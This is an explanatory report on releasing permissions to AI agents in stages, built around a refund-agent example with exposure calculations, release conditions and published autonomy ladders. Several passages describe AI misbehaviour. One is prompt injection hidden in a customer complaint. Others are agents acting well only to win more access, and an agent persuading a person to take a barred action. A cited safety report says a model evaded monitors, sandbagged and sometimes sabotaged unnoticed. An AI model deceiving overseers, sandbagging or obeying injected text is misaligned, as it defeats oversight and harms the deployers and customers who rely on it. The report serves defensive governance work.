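# Releasing permissions to deployed AI agents in stages

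## What it means to release permissions in stages

An organisation that releases permissions in stages deploys an AI agent with a few permissions, adds more as time passes or evidence comes in, and keeps the power to revoke them. The alternative is to set all of the agent's permissions once, at launch.

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions with tools, over several steps, for someone else. A chatbot that tells a customer how to return a kettle barely counts. A system that reads the customer's complaint, looks up the order, checks the carrier's tracking page, concludes that the kettle is lost and refunds the customer does count. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, treats the distinction as a matter of degree, in which a system is more of an agent the harder its goals are, the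 more complex its surroundings are, the better it handles surprises and the less it needs a person's help. The paper also distinguishes the developer, who trains or supplies the underlying model; the deployer, who builds and runs the system around that model and decides what it may do; and the user, who gives it particular tasks. One company can fill all three roles, but setting permissions is always the deployer's job.

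### Capability, permission and autonomy

Suppose an online retailer wants an agent to handle refund requests. Three questions about that agent sound alike and can have quite different answers.

An agent's *capability* is what it is able to do, such as reading a photo of a cracked plate, applying the returns policy and working out the right refund. Its *permission* is what it is allowed to do and has the technical access to do, such as issuing refunds up to a set amount with a working login for the payment system. Its *autonomy* is how far it may use a permission without a person approving each action, for example whether a refund goes out at once or a clerk checks it first.

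Each of these can change without the others. If the developer ships a better model overnight, the agent becomes more capable but its login stays the same. The two halves of "permission" can also differ. The retailer's instructions might forbid refunds above a certain sum while the agent's login still allows them. An assessment of what could go wrong should be based on the login, because the instructions alone don't prevent the agent from issuing those refunds.

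*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework written by ExxonMobil staff, describes a review procedure that rates an agent's capability and its allowed autonomy on separate five-level scales. The capability rating sets only the upper limit on autonomy. An agent that could run a whole workflow from a stated goal may be allowed only to give advice, while a less capable one may get more freedom if its scope is narrow. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay in the bottom three levels of allowed autonomy, where a person still does the task, makes the decision or supervises the work. This is one company's expectation, not a count of deployments, but it suggests that not every agent should end up at the top of the scale.

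Their scale of allowed autonomy widens the range of tasks and reduces human supervision at the same time. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies adopting agents, treats the two separately and uses "authority" for what this report calls permission. Separating them seems more useful for the refund agent. The retailer might raise the maximum refund and still have a clerk approve every payment, or it might drop the approval and keep the maximum very low. The first option relies on the clerk's attention, while the second relies on the payment system enforcing the maximum.

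An AI agent that can do a job may still start with limited access, as a new employee does however talented they are. The World Economic Forum makes this comparison but limits it, because an agent has no clear legal status, no moral responsibility and no reputation to protect. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) explains that companies can tolerate giving staff a great deal of authority because supervision, professional duty and the prospect of losing a job or facing a court constrain how they use it. Some of these controls can be adapted to software, such as turning a rule that two people must sign off a payment into an independent approval step. Fear of dismissal can't be, and it is an open question whether the prospect of further access could take its place. There is a precedent in lending, where some lenders secure a loan by remote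 lockout, disabling the borrower's device until payment resumes.

### The trouble with all or nothing

The retailer's most cautious option is read-only access. The agent looks up orders and works out what each customer should get, then a clerk opens the same order and sends the money. This loses most of the agent's value, which comes from completing the refund. Some risk also remains. The agent can still leak a customer's address, and Zheng and colleagues point out that an agent that only gives advice can worsen the decisions of people who follow it.

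Full access, by contrast, risks a large loss on the first day, when the retailer knows least about how the agent behaves. The *exposure* at any moment is the largest loss the agent could cause before someone notices and stops it. For refunds, this depends on how much the agent can pay at a time, how fast it can pay, and how long the problem goes unnoticed. Suppose the agent misreads a policy that offers "a refund or a replacement" and gives every customer both. A clerk would make that mistake a few dozen times before a colleague noticed, but an agent with unrestricted access to the payment system could repeat it all night.

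Testing the agent before switching everything on helps the retailer, but it can settle only so much in advance. Shavit and colleagues noted that agents often have to get a long sequence of actions right, so rare errors compound. An agent that is right 99 times in 100 at each of ten steps will complete all ten correctly about 90 times in 100, if the steps fail independently (0.99 to the tenth power is 0.904). The World Economic Forum recommends rehearsal in a sandbox, a copy of the working environment in which nothing irreversible can happen, but concedes that no sandbox reproduces the full complexity of real operation. The retailer can get some of the evidence it wants only once the agent is dealing with real customers.

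The main argument for stages is that they let the retailer collect that evidence while mistakes still do little harm. The World Economic Forum similarly advises beginning with work where errors have small consequences and are reversible, setting conservative limits, and treating any widening of the agent's authority as a controlled change that needs new evidence.

The drawback of releasing permissions in stages is that a good agent spends weeks doing less than it could, and somebody has to watch it. Human review is also less reliable than it sounds, because reviewers tire and, when the volume is high, start approving whatever the agent proposes. Both the World Economic Forum and Shavit and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. If a stage depends on a clerk reading every refund, it becomes less safe as the clerk gets through hundreds of them in a day.

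### Stages, schedules and the moves between them

A *stage* is a fixed set of permissions, limits and supervision that applies until the next decision. At one stage the refund agent might draft refunds for a clerk to send; at a later one it might pay small refunds by itself. An *access schedule* is the ordered stages together with the conditions for moving up or down. *Promotion* moves the agent to a stage with more permissions, and *demotion* moves it to a stage with fewer. *Revocation* withdraws a permission already granted. A demotion normally includes some revocations, but the retailer can also revoke a single permission, such as sending refunds to a card other than the one used for the purchase, and otherwise keep the agent at its current stage.

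A *release condition* is the event or evidence that opens the next stage. There are four common kinds. A date condition opens the stage at a set time, such as the end of the agent's first month. A contract term opens it when one party has done what an agreement requires, for instance when the developer has accepted liability for wrong refunds. A monitoring condition opens it when live checks on the agent are running and their readings are within set limits. A track-record condition opens it when the agent has handled enough cases to a high enough standard.

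A schedule can make permissions harder to gain than to lose. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) describes a framework for agents that take on work skill by skill, in which promotion requires both evidence of competence at the particular skill and a recorded human authorisation. If quality drops, the system automatically demotes the agent on that skill. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes an architecture with a similar asymmetry for agents that repair faults in large computer networks. Promotion requires good performance over a minimum period, on measures that include how often people override the agent. A burst of failures in one category of incident automatically lowers the agent's trust level for that category. This asymmetry makes sense when a wrong promotion does more harm than a wrong demotion, but less so when the agent's sudden absence would itself cause damage.

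In several recent designs, an agent can lose the permissions it gained through promotion. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), access rights last only as long as the agent keeps meeting the required measures of trust. Shajari describes authority as a reversible state, and gives the example of a trading agent cleared to trade alone under certain assumptions about market conditions. If the market becomes turbulent, the agent's authority should shrink, even though the agent itself hasn't changed. Similarly, a new returns policy in the week before Christmas might be a reason to reduce the refund agent's authority, because it earned its good record under the old policy.

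These are mostly designs, and the evidence that staging reduces harm is thin. Shajari tested one implementation with a simulated broker and found that its gateway refused orders authorised under out-of-date conditions. This is useful evidence that the implementation works in one setting, but it doesn't show whether a company using it would make fewer bad trades.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest ingredient is a rule of computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial paper of 1975, listed eight design principles for systems that guard information. One of them is least privilege: every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, the slides for a university course on computer security, reproduces the page, which gives the main purpose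 as limiting the damage from an accident or error. Another principle, fail-safe defaults, makes no access the starting point, so that each permission needs a reason. Together these two principles come close to describing the lowest stage of any access schedule. (Readers who go back to the 1975 paper should know that "capability" there means an unforgeable ticket granting access to something, close to the reverse of its meaning above.)

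Least privilege limits an agent's permissions to what its job requires. Staging also limits how much of the job the agent is given to what the evidence about it so far justifies. If the job is to settle all refund claims, least privilege alone would let the agent settle all of them from the first day.

The idea of levels of automation, in which a machine can do part of a job, goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how human operators supervise partly independent underwater vehicles. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. They stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A clerk who moves from issuing refunds to approving an agent's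 refunds has a different job, and might well be worse at it.

Research on adjustable autonomy then let the level of autonomy change during operation. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, posted online in 2011 but written about a decade earlier) described software assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered meals for a research group at the University of Southern California. An assistant that was unsure whether its user would make a meeting could decide by itself, ask the user, or delay the meeting to buy time. The researchers' first approach committed rigidly to either acting or asking, and it failed badly, partly because people don't always answer. They then built assistants that planned a sequence of handovers in advance. These assistants chose when to give up control, within constraints that users could impose, whereas in staged release the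 deployer decides when to change an agent's permissions. An agent doesn't gain permissions by judging itself ready for them.

Shavit and colleagues wrote the 2023 OpenAI paper when GPT-4, the company's leading model, could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. Several of their proposals have since become standard. They suggested requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, banning some other actions outright, and having agents periodically "time out" until a person reviews and reauthorises them. A time-out gives a permission an expiry date, which makes it a small access schedule. By 2026, researchers were designing the progression towards autonomy itself. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) sets out a path from agents that only recommend, through shared and supervised work, to agents that operate on their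 own within auditable policies. Under this proposal, agents advance at each step by demonstrating reliability. The paper's worked example, an agent that answers customers' emails, is an illustration rather than a real deployment.

### What staging guards against

An agent with access to money can do harm for at least three reasons, and a deployer who doesn't distinguish between them will collect the wrong evidence.

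The most common kind of failure is an honest mistake, such as misreading a date, applying last year's policy or paying the same claim twice. Someone who knows the right answers can estimate how often the agent makes such mistakes by checking its work on normal cases, and checking more cases improves the estimate.

Outsiders can also manipulate the agent. A customer might hide a line in a complaint stating that the account qualifies for an immediate full refund, and the agent might treat it as an instruction. This is prompt injection, one of the failure modes on the World Economic Forum's list. A month of ordinary refunds without errors is weak evidence that the agent can resist prompt injection, because perhaps nobody tried it. Raising the refund limit also makes the agent a more attractive target, so it may face more skilled attackers at the next stage. The retailer gets the relevant evidence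 by asking people to attack the agent on purpose.

An agent may also have aims of its own, meaning that its training has left it pursuing something other than what the deployer wants. This needn't involve consciousness or malice. The 2023 list of agent harms (failure, vulnerability and abuse) has no separate category for it, since "abuse" there means a person using the agent for harmful ends. But Shavit and colleagues did describe how an agent barred from some action might email a person and persuade them to take it instead, while hiding the likely effect from its user. The World Economic Forum wants tests to account for agents that behave deceptively during evaluation.

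This possibility is the hardest for a track record to rule out. An agent that behaves well because it shares the retailer's purpose and one that does so to get a bigger refund limit will produce the same clean month, and a second clean month does little to tell them apart. The retailer would need evidence of what the agent does when it has no reason to think anyone is checking, which is much harder to get than a count of correct refunds. If the payment system itself enforces a daily cap on the agent's total payouts, the cap limits the direct loss in all three cases, and the retailer can set it before knowing which case it faces.

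## Dividing an agent's authority into stages

A daily cap covers one kind of action. To divide up the rest of the refund agent's authority, the retailer first has to list everything the agent's logins and tools allow it to do. A job description will leave things out. For example, if someone set up the agent's account by copying a clerk's, the agent may also be able to cancel orders, edit delivery addresses and export the customer list.

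The list is fairly short when an agent has a fixed set of tools that each do a few named things. It is much longer for a computer-use agent, which operates a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that such an agent can take any action a person can take with a computer and a browser. For an agent like this, the retailer would have to list everything its accounts allow on every site it can reach, which is a decent reason to give a refund agent fixed tools instead.

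### Sorting actions by class and reversibility

Most of what a business agent does falls into five classes. It can *read* (look up an order), *write* (mark a claim as settled, which it could later undo), *send* (email a customer), *spend* (pay a refund) or *delete* (purge an order history that only a backup could restore). Mistakes in these classes do different kinds of harm. A wrong read changes no records, but it may expose someone's data. Nobody can unsend an email. The business can measure the loss from a wrong payment in dollars, which is hard to do for a leaked address.

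Actions also differ in how easily someone can undo them. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that saves changes to a repository, where the earlier versions survive, with an agent that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process. The refund agent's actions often become harder to undo over time. Anyone can correct a delivery address until the parcel leaves. The retailer can ask a customer to return a mistaken refund, but the customer may already have spent it.

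Deployers can easily misclassify a permission, for example by treating "edit the waiting list" as an ordinary, recoverable write. The Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), described an incident in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't reverse it.

Sometimes the retailer can make an action easier to reverse and reasonably release the permission sooner. It could hold each refund for a day so that a clerk has time to cancel the wrong ones, or let the agent deactivate accounts but not delete them. The hold would, however, make every honest customer wait an extra day.

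### Limits and supervision

Once the retailer has sorted the actions, it can limit each one in four ways. A limit on *amount* caps each refund and the total refunded. A limit on *rate* caps how many refunds the agent can issue in an hour or a day. A limit on *scope* restricts which cases the agent can handle, for example only domestic orders, with refunds going only to the card used for the purchase. A limit on *duration* ends the permission after a set time unless someone renews it.

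The retailer will usually need several of these limits together. A $50 maximum per refund still lets an agent pay a thousand refunds overnight. A daily total prevents that, but the agent could spend it all in the first five minutes, before an alarm reaches a person.

The remaining choice is who supervises the agent's work, how much of it they check, and whether they check it before or after an action takes effect. IMDA describes arrangements ranging from a person approving every action, to approval only at critical steps such as a payment above a set amount, to audits afterwards. The retailer has to set aside staff time for this. If a clerk needs three minutes to check a refund properly, checking 200 refunds a day takes ten hours, while checking a fifth of them takes two.

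### The refund schedule

Put together, these choices might give the retailer the following schedule.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Limits | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read claims and draft refunds | No payments | A clerk sends every refund |
| 1 | Issue refunds after approval | Only the refunds a clerk approves | A clerk approves each refund in advance |
| 2 | Issue small refunds by itself | $50 each, about 200 a day, $8,000 a day in total | A clerk reviews 20% the next day |
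| 3 | Issue larger refunds by itself | $500 each, $40,000 a day in total | As at stage 2 |
| 4 | Also change customer accounts | Refunds as at stage 3; account changes need limits of their own | As at stage 3, extended to account changes |

At stage 2, the cap on the daily total can stop the agent before it issues 200 refunds. If every refund were for the full $50, 200 of them would come to $10,000, and the cap would stop the agent after 160.

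The retailer can estimate its exposure at a stage by multiplying the daily cap by the number of days it would take someone to notice a problem and stop the agent. Two days is a reasonable figure here, because the clerk reads Monday's refunds on Tuesday, and the agent can pay out Tuesday's cap while the clerk is still reading.

Stage 2: $8,000 × 2 days = $16,000

Stage 3: $40,000 × 2 days = $80,000

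Promotion from stage 2 to stage 3 therefore multiplies the exposure by five. That ratio holds if detection takes equally long at both stages, but the possible loss grows with each day that a fault goes undetected. If nobody reviews refunds at weekends, a fault that starts on Friday can use up four daily caps before Monday's review is over, for a total of $32,000 at stage 2 and $160,000 at stage 3.

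The largest single refund goes up tenfold, which makes a given loss harder to detect, though it doesn't directly affect the calculation because the cap sets the most the agent can pay. To lose $8,000 at stage 2, the agent has to issue at least 160 wrong refunds, and a clerk who reads a random fifth of refunds will almost certainly see some of them. At stage 3, 16 wrong refunds are enough, and the chance that the clerk misses all of them is about 3% (0.8^16). A single wrong $500 refund has an 80% chance of escaping review. The same 20% review is therefore a weaker check at stage 3, and the retailer might do better to have the clerk read every refund above, say, $200 and a smaller sample of the rest.

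Faster detection could make up for the larger cap, but someone would have to stop the agent within 0.4 of a day, or just under ten hours, to keep exposure at stage 3 down to $16,000. This also requires an hourly limit to spread out the payments. The alternative is to add intermediate stages with caps of $16,000 and then $32,000. Each increase would then add less exposure, but each stage would need its own decision.

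The calculation assumes that every refund paid was wrong and that the retailer recovers none of the money, so it should overstate most losses. It also leaves out losses other than refunds, such as a leaked address.

### What the published ladders grade

Several groups have published scales of this kind, most with four or five levels ranging from a person doing the work to an agent doing it alone. The scales look similar but measure different things.

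Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade the user's role. At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*: both sides plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any moment. A *consultant*, at level 3, gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and acts over long stretches. An *approver* is involved only when the stakes are high, and an *observer* watches with little more than an emergency stop. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, which a developer can make differently for the same model with the same tools. (They also suggest that a third party could certify an agent's level.)

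This is a helpful way to design the screen a clerk works from, but it doesn't specify how much the agent can do. One of the paper's examples is a highly autonomous agent that runs all day in the background without supervision but is nearly harmless because it can only use a calculator.

Zheng and colleagues define Allowed Autonomy Levels, A1 to A5, by how much accountability the organisation is willing to take on. At A1, a mistake stays within a single request, and the person who made the request corrects it. At A3, the agent carries out several steps under supervision, and its actions need approval, a way to return to the previous step, or some other safeguard against harm. At A4, nobody supervises the steps, so failures mostly result from how people specified the goals and constraints. At A5, the organisation delegates the decisions themselves, and a failure is a failure of its policy.

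Zheng and colleagues apply this to two systems that ExxonMobil has deployed, keeping each system one level below what its capability would permit. Both decisions depend heavily on whether mistakes can be undone. One system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could run unsupervised, but a careless repair can corrupt the systems that use the data, so a person approves the consequential steps. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It only advises, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well.

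*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) gives each of an agent's skills its own level of authority. At *shadow*, the agent drafts actions but never carries them out. At *assist*, a person approves each draft. At *autonomous-sampled*, the agent acts and a person checks a sample of its actions. At *full*, it acts freely and is audited afterwards. A sales agent might have full authority to judge whether a prospect is worth pursuing but stay at shadow for negotiating contracts. Larsen and Moghaddam present the design in a position paper and haven't tested it.

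All three ladders mainly grade supervision, which doesn't change between stages 2 and 3 of the refund schedule. Both stages count as autonomous-sampled on one ladder, and nobody's role changes on the other two, yet the exposure rises from $16,000 to $80,000. Larsen and Moghaddam come closest to addressing this by requiring approval for refunds above a threshold, whatever the skill's level. *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, a FedScoop comment piece by the consultant Gleb Tsipursky, grades what an AI system can reach and change, from advice through reversible actions in a confined setting to consequential ones. This is closer to what the retailer needs, although three broad levels still wouldn't separate a $50 refund from a $500 one. ASD recommends starting with lower-risk uses and lists autonomy, privileges and operational scope as separate things to expand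 later. A retailer that uses a published ladder will have to add the refund amounts itself.

### Grading each skill or the whole agent

The main argument for grading by skill is that evidence of competence in one skill applies mainly to that skill. A thousand correct refunds for broken crockery are poor evidence that the agent can tell a customer from someone impersonating one. Grading by skill also lets the retailer withdraw one skill and keep the rest running. Even Zheng and colleagues, who rate whole systems, expect that individual workflows within their oil-field system may move up as checks on them improve.

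Deciding what counts as a skill is difficult. "Handle refunds" could be one skill or twenty, and finer divisions leave less evidence about each skill. If the agent's 200 refunds a day fall evenly into twenty skills, each skill gets ten cases a day, and the retailer will need a long time to learn anything about the rarer failures.

A more serious objection is that skills aren't separate inside the agent, because they share a model, usually a memory, and often a login. A hidden instruction that the agent picks up while reading a complaint can affect the payments it makes afterward. Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge two gaps of this sort in their design. The check on a skill's level controls whether the agent may use the skill but doesn't inspect what passes through it, so an agent trusted to send email could send the wrong data. The levels also apply only to actions, so nothing yet restricts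 what the agent reads.

The agents in the ExxonMobil data system are more capable together than separately. Zheng and colleagues rate each one at the third capability level, at which an agent can complete a task that a person has defined. Under a supervising agent, they can together find a gap, diagnose its cause and start a repair, which puts the system at the fourth level. Zheng and colleagues therefore conclude that an assessor should rate the system as a whole.

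A falsified log entry is evidence about all of an agent's skills, because whatever led the agent to falsify it probably isn't confined to one skill, whereas an arithmetic slip in one skill is little evidence about the others. A sensible compromise is to grant permissions skill by skill, cap the agent's total spending across them, and count signs of deception against the whole agent. The refund schedule is simple enough that it can treat the agent as one unit, although stage 4 really adds a different skill.

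### When nobody knows whether the agent is aligned

The retailer may not know whether its agent is aligned, meaning that it pursues what the retailer wants. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models a similar problem in medicine, and its result gives some theoretical support for limiting how many cases an AI can influence.

Suppose a hospital knows that 30% of a group of patients need a risky treatment, but not which 30%. It can give an AI an extra fact about each patient, ask how that fact relates to the need for treatment, and use the answer to decide whom to treat. Treating someone who needs it scores +1, treating someone who doesn't scores −1, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. The AI is either fully aligned or fully hostile. A hostile AI can lie, but the hospital would catch any answer that contradicts what it already knows.

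The hospital controls how many patients the extra fact singles out. Suppose it picks a fact that is true of only 10% of them. In the best case, all of these patients need treatment, the AI reports this, and the hospital scores +0.10 per patient in the whole group. In the worst case, none of them needs treatment, a hostile AI claims that they all do, and the score is −0.10. The AI can't get the other 90% treated, because it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment. That would be 45% of the whole group, and the hospital knows that only 30% need it.

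This is their benchmark case, which applies when fewer than a third or more than two thirds of every subgroup need treatment. Each extra percentage point of patients the AI can influence improves the best case by 0.01 and worsens the worst case by 0.01. The rate stays constant until the share reaches the 30% who need treatment, after which there is no further benefit.

A constant rate makes the result harder to use as a defense of stages. If the hospital weighs the two cases by how likely it thinks each one is, it should give the AI the full 30% when alignment is more likely than not, and nothing when it is less likely. An intermediate share is never strictly better than both the full 30% and nothing. An intermediate share makes sense if the hospital has a fixed limit on the harm it will accept, as in Fudenberg and Liang's example of a designer who will tolerate mistreating at most 10% of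 patients. The retailer's caps are limits of that kind.

In the middle range the trade-off gets worse, and partial access can then be the better choice. If 40% of patients need treatment and the fact singles out exactly 40%, a hostile AI can claim that nobody in that group needs treatment and that two thirds of the remaining 60% do. This claim matches the overall rate the hospital knows (two thirds of 60% is 40%), so the hospital treats the 60%, and possibly none of them needs it. The best case is +0.4 and the worst is −0.6. If the fact had singled out just under 20%, the best and worst cases would have been about +0.2 and −0.2. Moving from the smaller share to the larger one improves the best case by 0.2 but worsens the worst case by 0.4, so a hospital that puts the chance of a hostile AI between a third and a half should stay with the smaller share.

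In the model, the hospital decides once, learns nothing from the outcome, and takes advice but makes the final choice itself. The refund agent at stage 2, by contrast, pays people directly, and the retailer watches what happens before moving it to stage 3. The model also assumes every mistake is equally harmful. A retailer using it should limit the agent's share of the money as well as its share of the claims, because one wrong $500 refund costs as much as ten wrong $50 ones.

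### Permissions that combine and actions that add up

A schedule can set sensible limits on every permission and still be unsafe, because an agent can combine permissions. Changing a customer's saved card and sending a refund to a saved card are both routine clerical tasks, but an agent that can do both can replace the card on someone's account and then refund an old order to the new card. Stage 4 of the refund schedule may therefore be the riskiest promotion, even though it appears to add only a few clerical tasks to stage 3.

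The exposure calculation reflects this only if the retailer revises the days to detection. A clerk who reviews the refund sees money going to the card on file, so the retailer may discover the fraud only when the real customer complains. If that takes 30 days, the exposure is $1.2 million, fifteen times the figure for stage 3, even though the daily cap is still $40,000. Keeping refunds to the card that originally paid would prevent this particular type of fraud.

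Permission to read and permission to send are also risky together, because an agent with both can email customer data to a stranger. Splitting them between separate agents helps, and IMDA considers the ability to define each agent's permissions separately an advantage of using several agents. Splitting them helps much less if the agent that reads can pass messages to the agent that sends.

Before each promotion, then, the retailer should check the new permission against every permission the agent already has. If the agent has ten permissions, an eleventh adds ten pairs to check, which is an afternoon's work. Chains of three or four permissions are too numerous to check this way. ASD and its international partners warned in May 2026 that risks such as privilege escalation and gaps in accountability can interact unpredictably. Their joint guidance on adopting agents, quoted by ASIS, an association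 of security professionals, adds that these combined risks get harder to predict, observe and contain as agents gain authority. If that's right, a pairwise check is least reliable at the top of the schedule, where the exposure is largest.

Small actions can also add up. At stage 2 the agent can't pay a $500 claim, but it could pay the same customer $50 ten times, either by mistake or because the customer talked it into it. A limit per customer prevents this. Running several copies of an agent raises the same problem. If the retailer runs five copies at stage 2 and each has its own $8,000 cap, together they can pay $40,000 a day. That equals the stage 3 cap, though none of them has been promoted to stage 3, so the cap has to cover all the copies combined.

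Small, steady losses are the hardest to catch. Suppose the agent wrongly pays two $50 refunds a day, and they look correct even to a clerk who reads them. A loss of $100 a day is far too small for any limit on single refunds or daily totals to stop, but it passes stage 2's calculated exposure of $16,000 after 160 days and comes to $36,500 in a year. The retailer might notice by comparing each month's refunds with what its clerks used to pay on a similar volume of orders, although a difference of $100 a day could easily be hidden by ordinary variation.

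## Choosing what opens the next stage

Losses as small as $100 a day take time to notice, and waiting is the simplest release condition the retailer can set. Other possible conditions are a contract term, a working monitor or a record of good conduct. These conditions protect against different problems, so most promotions need more than one.

### Dates

A date condition takes no work to run and everyone can plan around it, but it requires no evidence of how the agent has performed. In 30 days at stage 2, an agent handling 200 refunds a day would get through about 6,000, while one that the retailer switched on and hardly used might handle 60, and both would move to the next stage at the same time.

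Promotion on a set date would also advance an agent that had done badly, unless someone stepped in. It is safer to treat the date as the earliest day a person may decide, so the agent stays at its current stage if nobody decides.

Waiting helps when mistakes surface late. If a customer takes 30 days to notice that a refund went to the wrong card, a retailer that decides on June 1 is judging most of May's refunds too early. The retailer could leave 30 days between the last refund it counts and the decision.

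A date can be nearly enough to open the next stage when that stage adds almost no exposure. In *The Digital Apprentice*, an agent first watches people work and produces nothing. After a set number of sessions, a person can authorise it to start drafting without testing its performance. This seems reasonable because a person reviews every draft before it takes effect. All later promotions have performance criteria.

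### Contract terms

A contract condition might require the developer to pay a deposit, buy insurance or accept liability for wrong refunds, or it might require a customer to prove who they are.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes how a deposit could work when agents hire one another. The agent taking on a task first places money in escrow. The work counts as successful unless the client puts up a matching sum to challenge it within a set period. If an automatic process can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides whether to return the deposit.

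The developer would have to deposit $80,000 to cover the exposure at stage 3 of the refund schedule. If it deposited $20,000, the retailer could still lose $60,000. If the challenge period lasts 14 days and a fraud takes 30 days to surface, the developer will already have its deposit back. The DeepMind proposal allows for errors that emerge late, but after the challenge period ends it relies on damage to the reputation of whoever did the work.

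These terms protect the retailer or identify someone it can pursue, but they are little guide to how the agent will behave. It is as likely to send a wrong refund the day after the developer pays the deposit as the day before. The terms may provide some indirect evidence, since a developer that volunteers to risk $80,000 is probably fairly confident in its product, and an insurer may examine the agent before setting a premium. But a developer with no assets has little to lose by accepting unlimited liability. Payment of an ordinary fee is even weaker evidence, because having a reason to pay doesn't imply having a reason to behave well when unobserved.

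Contract terms are most useful when the possible loss is financial and a solvent party can cover it. They do much less for a customer whose home address the agent has leaked.

### Monitoring

A monitoring condition keeps a stage open only while a working monitor covers it. Suppose a program compares every refund with the original order and alerts a clerk within minutes if the agent has paid too much. The retailer could allow stage 3 only while this program is running. If the program crashes, the agent goes back to stage 2 until the program is running again.

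The monitor gives the retailer a good chance of finding faults quickly, but only faults it can recognise. A program that checks amounts, for example, will miss a refund of the right amount sent to the wrong person. The monitor is also not evidence that faults are rare.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* distinguishes monitoring a task's outcome from monitoring its process, meaning the steps the agent takes and the resources it uses. Process monitoring requires more resources, but it could reveal that the agent has been opening accounts unrelated to the claim. Some process monitors also read the reasoning a model writes as it works, but that reasoning doesn't always match what is going on inside the model.

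OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September, reports evidence of this difficulty. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers. But Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. These were adversarial tests, and Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. Still, they are a reason to call a monitor "working" only if it has recently caught planted faults. The retailer can test its monitor by planting wrong refunds, but only of the kinds it has thought of.

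Monitors also raise false alarms. OpenAI warned customers that its own monitors might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. In ChatGPT or Codex, its coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. The retailer must also decide whether an alarm prompts a review or stops the task. If no clerk is on duty at 3 a.m., an alarm should probably stop payments until morning.

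Monitoring makes sense for any stage where the agent could do a lot of damage before a person would ordinarily notice. If an action is irreversible and a single mistake would be serious, an alarm comes too late, so the retailer needs to require approval in advance.

### Track record

A track record is the most direct evidence about the agent itself. Under the rule in *The Digital Apprentice*, the deployer divides the agent's work on one skill into consecutive batches and calculates the share of outputs in each batch that a person had to correct. The agent qualifies for promotion only if the latest share is below a fixed ceiling and lower than it was three batches earlier. If the deployer has a reliable program for scoring quality, enough outputs in the latest batch must also reach a pass mark.

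Suppose the ceiling is 5%. If the rule is taken literally, an agent whose correction rate has fallen from 8% to 3% qualifies, but one that needed no corrections in either batch doesn't, because its rate hasn't fallen. The retailer would do better to use the ceiling alone.

A low correction rate can also mean that the reviewer has stopped reading carefully. *The Digital Apprentice* acknowledges this and recommends planting errors from time to time. A low correction rate is informative if the reviewer catches nine out of ten planted errors, but not if they catch only two.

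The choice of cases can also distort a record. *Intelligent AI Delegation* points out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. The refund agent could do this without meaning to deceive, by passing every confusing claim to a clerk. The retailer should therefore assign the claims itself and count how many the agent hands back.

Even an accurate record covers only the work the agent has done. A $400 claim for a laptop is harder to judge from a photo than a $50 claim for crockery, and a fraudulent one brings in more money. While the agent is still at stage 2, the retailer can gather some evidence on larger claims by having it draft those refunds for a clerk to decide on and send. This tests the agent's judgement without letting it pay the claims, but doesn't show what it does when nobody checks first.

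The retailer should require a track record before moving the agent to a stage that removes a human check or raises the amounts at stake. The number of cases in that record should depend on the failure rate the retailer is willing to accept.

### Certificates from an outside body

A retailer that buys an agent may not be able to test it properly. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, test the agent and issue an *autonomy certificate*. This digital document would give the highest level on their five-level scale at which the agent can operate. It would apply to one combination of model, instructions and tools in one working environment.

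The developer first prepares an *autonomy case*, which gives evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. Feng and colleagues adapt this from the *safety case*, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a given setting. At level 4, where the user is an approver, the developer of a refund agent might have to show that the agent stops and asks before any consequential payment.

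The developer then gives the outside body the autonomy case and a working copy of the agent, and the body runs its own private tests. If the agent behaves as the case claims, the body issues the certificate, and the developer stores it with the agent's technical details, where other developers and agents can read it. If it doesn't, the body asks the developer to revise the agent or the case. A new tool or working environment can invalidate the certificate, so the developer has to repeat the procedure after such a change, though the body might review a minor update more quickly.

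Feng and colleagues suggest testing agents with an *assisted evaluation*. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses the pass mark, a person gives more help in each new round until it passes, and the help it needed determines its level.

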